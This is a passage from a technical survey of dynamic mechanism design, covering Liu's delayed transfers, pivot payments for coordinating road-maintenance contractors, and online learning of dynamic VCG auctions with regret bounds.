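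The delayed transfers can also be added to an auction that looks ordinary. Suppose each of two bidders values an object at his own signal plus twice the other's. With signals of 3 and 5, the values are 13 and 11, so the bidder with the lower signal should win. In Liu's auction, the lowest bid wins. The bids are three times the signals, 9 and 15, and the winner pays 15. Next period he receives an adjustment based on the other bidder's new bid, worth 4 on average after discounting. His expected gain is $13-15+4=2$, the difference between the two values.

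### The last period

Nobody reports anything after the last period, so the planner has no evidence to check the final reports against. Liu therefore requires that ordinary payments can achieve the efficient decision in that period while making honesty an ex post equilibrium. The oil example meets this requirement because B is the informed firm in the second auction. If A were the informed firm in both auctions, the second would fail just as the first does on its own.

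In the last period, it is not enough for honesty to be best on average, because agents could use their reports in the previous period to manipulate the planner's beliefs. Alternatively, the planner can fix the last decision in advance and choose efficiently until then, with a loss that becomes negligible as the number of periods grows. But final reports then no longer affect the agents who make them, so those agents are merely indifferent between honesty and lying, as in Mezzetti's second stage.

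With no last period, the requirement disappears. The correlation must then not fade over time, or the transfers could grow without limit.

### When information evolves independently

If the two areas were unrelated, B's report would reveal nothing about A's. For this case, Liu (2014), in *Efficient Dynamic Mechanisms in Environments with Interdependent Valuations*, constructs payments that do not depend on history, provided each agent's information is a single number.

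As agent $i$'s signal rises, the efficient decision changes at certain thresholds. For each threshold he passes, he pays what the others lose from the change, now and later. The planner calculates this loss at the threshold, not at the agent's reported signal, so the agent can't affect the price by exaggerating. For example, B's price in the second auction is 11 because A loses a licence worth 11 when the oil reaches 6 units. With private values, the payments reduce to the dynamic pivot mechanism.

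Honesty is a periodic ex post equilibrium under two conditions, for some ordering of the decisions:

- If a higher decision gives a larger total payoff than a lower one at some signal of agent $i$, it also does so at every higher signal.
- Agent $i$'s own gain from a higher decision, including his future payoffs and payments, increases with his signal.

The first auction violates the second condition because A should give up the licence when its signal is high, even though a high signal makes the licence worth more to A. The conditions are also hard to check in advance because they concern continuation values, which the planner can calculate only by solving the whole problem, including the later payments.

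### Weak correlation and uncertain odds

The bonuses grow quickly as the evidence weakens. If $p is the probability that both areas hold the same amount, the equations give bonuses of $9\pm3/(2p-1)$. The last column shows how far the true probability can fall below the government's figure before A starts to lie.

| Government's figure for $p$ | Bonus if B reports 4 | Bonus if B reports 6 | A is honest if the true $p$ is at least |
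|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.25 | 12.75 | 0.767 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 15 | 0.667 |
| 0.6 | −6 | 24 | 0.567 |
| 0.51 | −141 | 159 | 0.507 |

In the last row, A may have to pay 141 after honestly giving up a licence worth 11. For the transfers based on convex independence, Liu proves an upper limit of

$$\frac1\delta\Big(1+\frac4\varepsilon\Big)$$

times the largest total payoff of the other agents, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far each row of probabilities lies from every average of the others. The limit therefore also becomes very large as the correlation weakens.

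The government needs to know the probability most precisely when it has the least evidence. With a figure of 0.75, it can overstate the probability by up to 0.083 before A starts lying about both amounts, but with 0.51 it can overstate it by only 0.003. In a real sale, the government would have to estimate this probability from past fields, and few estimates would be accurate to a third of a percentage point.

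Large bonuses also encourage collusion. Suppose $p=0.6$ and B has won the first area and finds 4 units in the second. If B reports 6, A's bonus rises by 30. B loses 5 by buying the second licence, and A loses a licence worth 7, so the firms together gain 18.

Liu assumes that agents know the probabilities, are risk-neutral, can pay any amount, and neither collude nor default. The conditions also exclude some natural cases, such as a firm whose signal combines the amount of oil with an unrelated private cost. If the firm's value is the sum of an oil term and a cost term, the planner can use delayed transfers for the oil and the dynamic pivot mechanism for the cost.

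Paying every agent the others' payoffs requires outside money, as it does under the team mechanism. When the process has no last period, Liu instead sets the transfers so that each agent expects an equal share of each period's total payoff. Agents still want to maximise the total, and the transfers sum to zero on average if everyone is honest.

With correlation over time and no last period, the same method can make honesty optimal under any decision rule, even an inefficient one. Liu regards such results as "somewhat unrealistic" and a possible sign of the theory's limits, because even a very weak correlation is enough if agents can bear unlimited risks.

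## Running the mechanism: road maintenance and auctions with unknown probabilities

To charge pivot payments, a planner has to solve the whole planning problem once with all the agents and once more for each agent left out. Researchers at Delft University of Technology tried this for road maintenance, assuming the planner knows all the probabilities. Vincent Leon and Rasoul Etesami asked whether a seller who doesn't know them can learn them while running the auctions.

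### Contractors on one road network

In 2012, the authorities in Essen, Germany, closed a section of the A40 motorway for three months instead of narrowing it for two years. This avoided traffic delays worth an estimated €3.5 million. Scharpff, Spaan and colleagues (2013), in *Planning under Uncertainty for Coordinating Infrastructural Maintenance*, use this example to show what good planning can save. They study a road authority that has to coordinate several contractors, each responsible for its own roads. Contractor $i$'s profit is

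$$u_i=W_i-C_i-Q_i-\ell_i .$$

Here $W_i$ is contractor $i$'s revenue from completed jobs and $C_i$ is the cost of doing them. $Q_i$ is a charge or reward for the final condition of its roads, and $\ell_i$ is a charge for the extra traffic delay its work causes. Only the contractor knows its costs, which may vary with the season. Jobs can fail or overrun with known probabilities. The authority combines the contractors' situations into one Markov decision problem, finds the best policy and sets payments by the same dynamic pivot rule as for the shared machine.

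Suppose contractor A starts repairing a road in week 1. It finishes that week with probability 0.5 and otherwise also needs week 2. Contractor B has a one-week job on a parallel road, which would cost it 4 in week 2 or 7 in week 3. If both work in the same week, road users lose 10. B should therefore work in week 2 if A has finished and in week 3 otherwise, at an average cost of 5.5. The best fixed schedule puts B in week 3 and costs 7.

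Without A, B would work in week 2 at a cost of 4, so A pays 1.5 in week 1 for the risk it imposes on B. B has no reason to exaggerate the cost of waiting. If B claims that working in week 3 would cost it 20, the authority lets B work beside A when A is late. B then saves 3 but pays 10 for the traffic jam.

This payment relies on the authority knowing how often A is late. In *Collective Decision Making through Self-regulation* (Scharpff, 2020), contractors report these probabilities too, and the worked example calculates the payments from their reports, so A could avoid paying the 1.5 by claiming that it is never late. Making A pay 3 when a delay actually happens would remove the incentive to misreport, as payments based on results did for a job that may fail.

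If contractors know all their costs at the start and everyone sees the delays, the authority could also use a single payment for the whole policy. Scharpff argues that this would fail, giving the example of a contractor who exaggerates a cost that arises only after a delay. But by Scharpff's figures, the contractor loses 2.1 on average by lying, because the lie saves it 4 if the delay happens, which has a probability of 0.1, but raises its payment by 2.5 in every case.

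### How quickly the problem grows

If each contractor can be in 20 different states, two contractors have 400 joint states and five have 3.2 million. The space of joint plans grows even faster. Scharpff, Roijers and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions (Extended version)*, give its size as proportional to

$$h\,|S|^{2n}\,|A|^{n}$$

for $n$ contractors, $h$ periods, and at most $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions per contractor. With 20 states and three actions, each additional contractor multiplies the space by $20^2\times3=1{,}200$.

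The 2013 work reduced one part of this growth. Five contractors with three possible jobs each have $3^5=243$ joint choices per period. If the planning program instead lets them choose in turn and then carries out all the choices together, it needs only 15 actions. Using one shared action for everyone's first job, another for the second and another for the third reduces this to three. The program must track more variables, but it can handle these more easily than a long list of actions.

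Scharpff and colleagues tested this on one-period jobs that may fail, allowing three hours per problem on a 1.6 GHz computer. The grouped version solved problems with five contractors and three jobs each, while the other two versions did not finish. The running time still grew exponentially with the number of contractors, but only about linearly with the number of jobs per contractor.

Jobs that last several periods and may overrun were much harder to plan. For these, the researchers calculated one contractor's best plan at a time, given the plans of the others. This usually took a few minutes for small problems, but with three roads per contractor it reached the one-day limit on computing time at about six periods.

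Joint planning lowered costs when it was possible. In 60 problems with two contractors, total costs were much higher on average when each contractor planned alone. Letting the contractors revise their plans in response to each other three times removed part of the extra cost. In a two-page summary, Scharpff and colleagues called the project, to the best of their knowledge, the first application of dynamic mechanism design to a real-world problem, but said it needed more research before it could be used on real networks.

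The 2015 method, CoRe, exploits the fact that most jobs don't interfere with one another. It stores the other contractors' actions separately only where they change a contractor's payoff. It discards any partial plan whose best possible result is worse than a result it can already guarantee. Once two contractors have finished all the jobs that could interfere, it plans the rest of their work separately. According to Scharpff, CoRe is at least ten times faster than the alternatives, and a thousand times faster on some problems. But Scharpff left problems with four contractors out of some later experiments because they were too complex.

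Letting each contractor respond only to its own new information takes less computation than joint planning. This approach did as well as joint planning in about half of the random two-contractor problems that Scharpff and colleagues tested. In problems where contractors had to respond to each other's delays, it lost 33% of the value on average and up to 75%.

### When the plan is only nearly optimal

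If a planner can't find the best policy and settles for a good one, the Groves proof no longer applies, because it assumes an efficient decision.

Suppose two contractors, A and B, each have a one-week job. Week 1 would cost either of them 2. Week 2 would cost A 8 and B 5. If both work in the same week, road users lose 10. The best plan is for A to work in week 1 and B in week 2, at a total cost of 7. To save time, the authority starts by giving each contractor its cheapest week, then moves one contractor at a time, beginning with A, as long as a move lowers the total.

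| | A is honest | A claims that week 2 would cost it 15 |
|---|---|---|
| A works in | week 2 | week 1 |
| B works in | week 1 | week 2 |
| A's cost | 8 | 2 |
| A's pivot payment | 0 | 3 |
| A's total loss | 8 | 5 |
| Total cost of the plan | 10 | 7 |

If A is honest, the authority moves it to week 2 and then stops, because moving either contractor alone from there would raise the total. A gains 3 by lying, and the lie also improves the plan.

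This is true of Groves payments in general. As long as an agent can't influence the constant term, he gains only from lies that lead to a better plan, measured by his true payoff plus the others' reported payoffs. But to find such a lie, an agent has to work out how the planner's method fails and guess how others will try to correct it. If he guesses wrong, the plan may get worse. Scharpff warns that the guarantees of participation and no deficit don't carry over to approximate plans either.

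Some shortcuts keep honesty optimal. The Groves proof works for any fixed set of plans, provided that the planner always chooses the best one in the set and reports can't change the set. In the first example, an authority that considered only fixed schedules would lose 1.5 on average, but could still make honesty optimal. The planner can also give the agents' payoffs fixed weights and adjust the payments to match. Economists call such rules affine maximizers. *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (2024) searches among them for a rule that best serves the designer's objective, when agents report only their payoffs and the planner takes all the actions.

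Scharpff also considers a method without central planning. The contractors submit plans in turn, each responding to the others' plans, until nobody wants to change, and they don't have to reveal their costs. This process reaches an equilibrium if the traffic cost depends only on how many contractors are working in an area and never falls as that number rises. However, the resulting plan can be arbitrarily far from the best one.

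### People in the contractors' role

Scharpff ran a game with 95 participants in seven sessions to see how people respond to charges for traffic delays. The participants included students, engineers, trainees at the Dutch national road authority and maintenance professionals. Scharpff, Schraven and colleagues later published the study in *Can multiple contractors self-regulate their joint service delivery?* (2021).

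Each session had five contractor roles with four projects each. For each project, players chose a date and one of four methods, which differed in cost, duration and traffic delay. All but the low-risk method had a 33% chance of overrunning. Players paid €1 in game money for every extra hour of traffic delay they caused. They first planned alone, then saw the combined plan and revised their schedules until everyone accepted the plan. Dice rolls then determined which projects overran. The most profitable player in each session won a €2.50 scratch card, and everyone in the session with the least expected traffic delay won a €10 voucher.

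The players could have gained by coordinating, but in three of the seven sessions they only settled individual conflicts, two or three players at a time. They also cared more about profit and less about traffic than their answers to an earlier questionnaire had suggested. The table shows average results for groups whose members knew each other and for groups of strangers.

| Group | Expected profit before traffic charges (€) | Expected traffic delay (hours) | Profit after charges (€) |
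|---|---|---|---|
| Members did not know each other | 47,700 | 28,300 | 19,400 |
| Members knew each other | 42,000 | 23,100 | 18,900 |

Groups whose members knew each other caused 18% less delay but earned slightly less after charges, so familiarity affected their planning more than their earnings. Scharpff concludes that strong social ties may be necessary for such charges to produce cooperation. This conclusion is tentative because there were only seven sessions, all with the charge.

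The game provides little evidence about whether players would report honestly under pivot payments. They paid a fixed price per hour of delay and negotiated their own schedules, so nobody had to report private costs to a planner.

### Learning the probabilities while selling

The road authority knew how often jobs overran. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes this kind of planning from reinforcement learning, in which the planner must learn by trial how its decisions affect what happens next.

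*Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) studies a seller who holds auctions indefinitely. The market is always in one of $S$ publicly visible states. The state and the seller's choice among $A$ allocations determine each bidder's average value, between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of the next state.

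If the seller knew the probabilities, each bidder could submit a table of values once, before the first auction. The seller would then choose the allocation rule with the highest long-run average payoff. The seller would also calculate each bidder's pivot payment from long-run averages, so that bidder's payment would be the same in every auction. Because bidders would report only once, honesty would be a dominant strategy, as it was for the power schedule without chance.

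In the learning version, the seller knows neither the probabilities nor anyone's average values. Bidders discover what an allocation was worth to them only after receiving it, then report that value. Ma and Kumar proposed learning firms' parameters from their reports in a day-ahead market, but here the seller learns from the auctions themselves. The algorithm divides them into blocks of increasing length:

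1. The seller adopts a new allocation rule and charges nothing for a while, until the market has settled into its new long-run pattern.
2. The seller keeps the same rule for the rest of the block, charges fixed prices and records the reported values and changes of state.
3. At the end of the block, the seller updates the range of plausible values and probabilities and calculates a new rule and new prices.

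The third step requires solving $n+1$ linear programs for $n$ bidders, one for the rule and one for each price. Each variable is the long-run share of auctions in which a particular combination of state, allocation and next state occurs.

The prices depend on what would happen without each bidder, but the seller never runs the auctions without them. The seller therefore considers only rules under which every combination of state and allocation occurs in at least a share $\delta$ of auctions. This provides data on allocations the seller would otherwise avoid, and makes it harder for a dishonest bidder to keep the seller from learning about part of the market. The loss from this forced exploration is at most proportional to a chosen number $\varepsilon$.

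To calculate a bidder's price, the seller takes a high estimate of what the others could get without that bidder and subtracts a low estimate of what they get now. Bidders therefore tend to pay slightly too much. Leon and Etesami also describe a version with the estimates reversed, in which bidders tend to pay slightly too little.

### What the learning costs

Regret is the total amount lost over $T$ auctions compared with the mechanism that knows the probabilities. Leon and Etesami bound three forms of it, assuming honest bidders. The table omits logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the market and on $\delta$.

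| Form of regret | What it measures | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Social welfare | lost total payoff | $n(\varepsilon T+T^{2/3})$ |
| Seller's | lost commission and payments | $n^2(\varepsilon T+T^{2/3})$ |
| Bidders' | lost utility after payments | $n^2(\varepsilon T+T^{2/3})$ |

The power 2/3 comes from the length of the blocks. The proof relies on at least one new observation of every combination of state and allocation per block, so the estimation error in block $k$ is of order $1/\sqrt k$. The block's length is of order $\sqrt k$, so each block adds a roughly constant loss. After $K$ blocks, the total loss is of order $K$ and the number of auctions $T$ is of order $K^{3/2}$, so the loss is of order $T^{2/3}$.

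The term $\varepsilon T$ remains because the seller never stops exploring. Leon and Etesami say that a seller who knows $T$ in advance can choose $\varepsilon$ of order $T^{-1/3}$ to bring all three forms of regret down to order $T^{2/3}$. But their full bound also contains the factor $\delta^{-1/3}$, which grows as exploration becomes rarer. If $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, this choice gives a bound of order $T^{7/9}$. Choosing $\varepsilon$ of order $T^{-1/4}$ would lower it to order $T^{3/4}$. The bound on the average loss per auction would then fall tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in the number of auctions.

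Earlier work dealt with simpler markets. Kandasamy and colleagues studied a bandit version, in which the market has no changing state. Qiu and colleagues allowed the state to change, but their market regularly returned to its starting point. In both settings, the best regret any algorithm can guarantee is of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

### Approximate truthfulness

Leon and Etesami call the mechanism approximately truthful if a bidder can't raise his long-run average utility by lying. Lying may still raise his utility over any fixed number of auctions, as in Satchidanandan and Dahleh's repeated electricity market. For a given $\delta$, the proof bounds the total gain over $T$ auctions at order $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 over a million auctions, or 0.01 per auction.

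The other bidders may lie too, but only in a fixed way that depends on the current state and allocation. This excludes bidders who change their reports in response to earlier decisions, like the third neighbour with the two bridges. The guarantee that an honest bidder doesn't lose by taking part holds however the others behave, but it also applies only to the long-run average.

The long run can take many auctions to reach. Suppose there are ten states and three allocations, every state follows every other with probability at least 0.05, $\delta$ is 0.01, and the seller accepts a 5% risk in the formula for the block length. The first block then lasts about 51,000 auctions. During this block, the seller uses a rule that ignores the bidders' values and charges everyone 1 per auction, the most that any allocation could be worth to them. An advertising exchange might run that many auctions quickly,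 but a daily electricity market would need about 140 years.

The algorithm also requires that any state can follow any other, whatever the seller does. This lets the market recover from bad decisions and from lies that lead to a bad state. But the requirement rules out decisions with permanent effects, so the guarantees don't cover contractors working through a list of one-off repairs.
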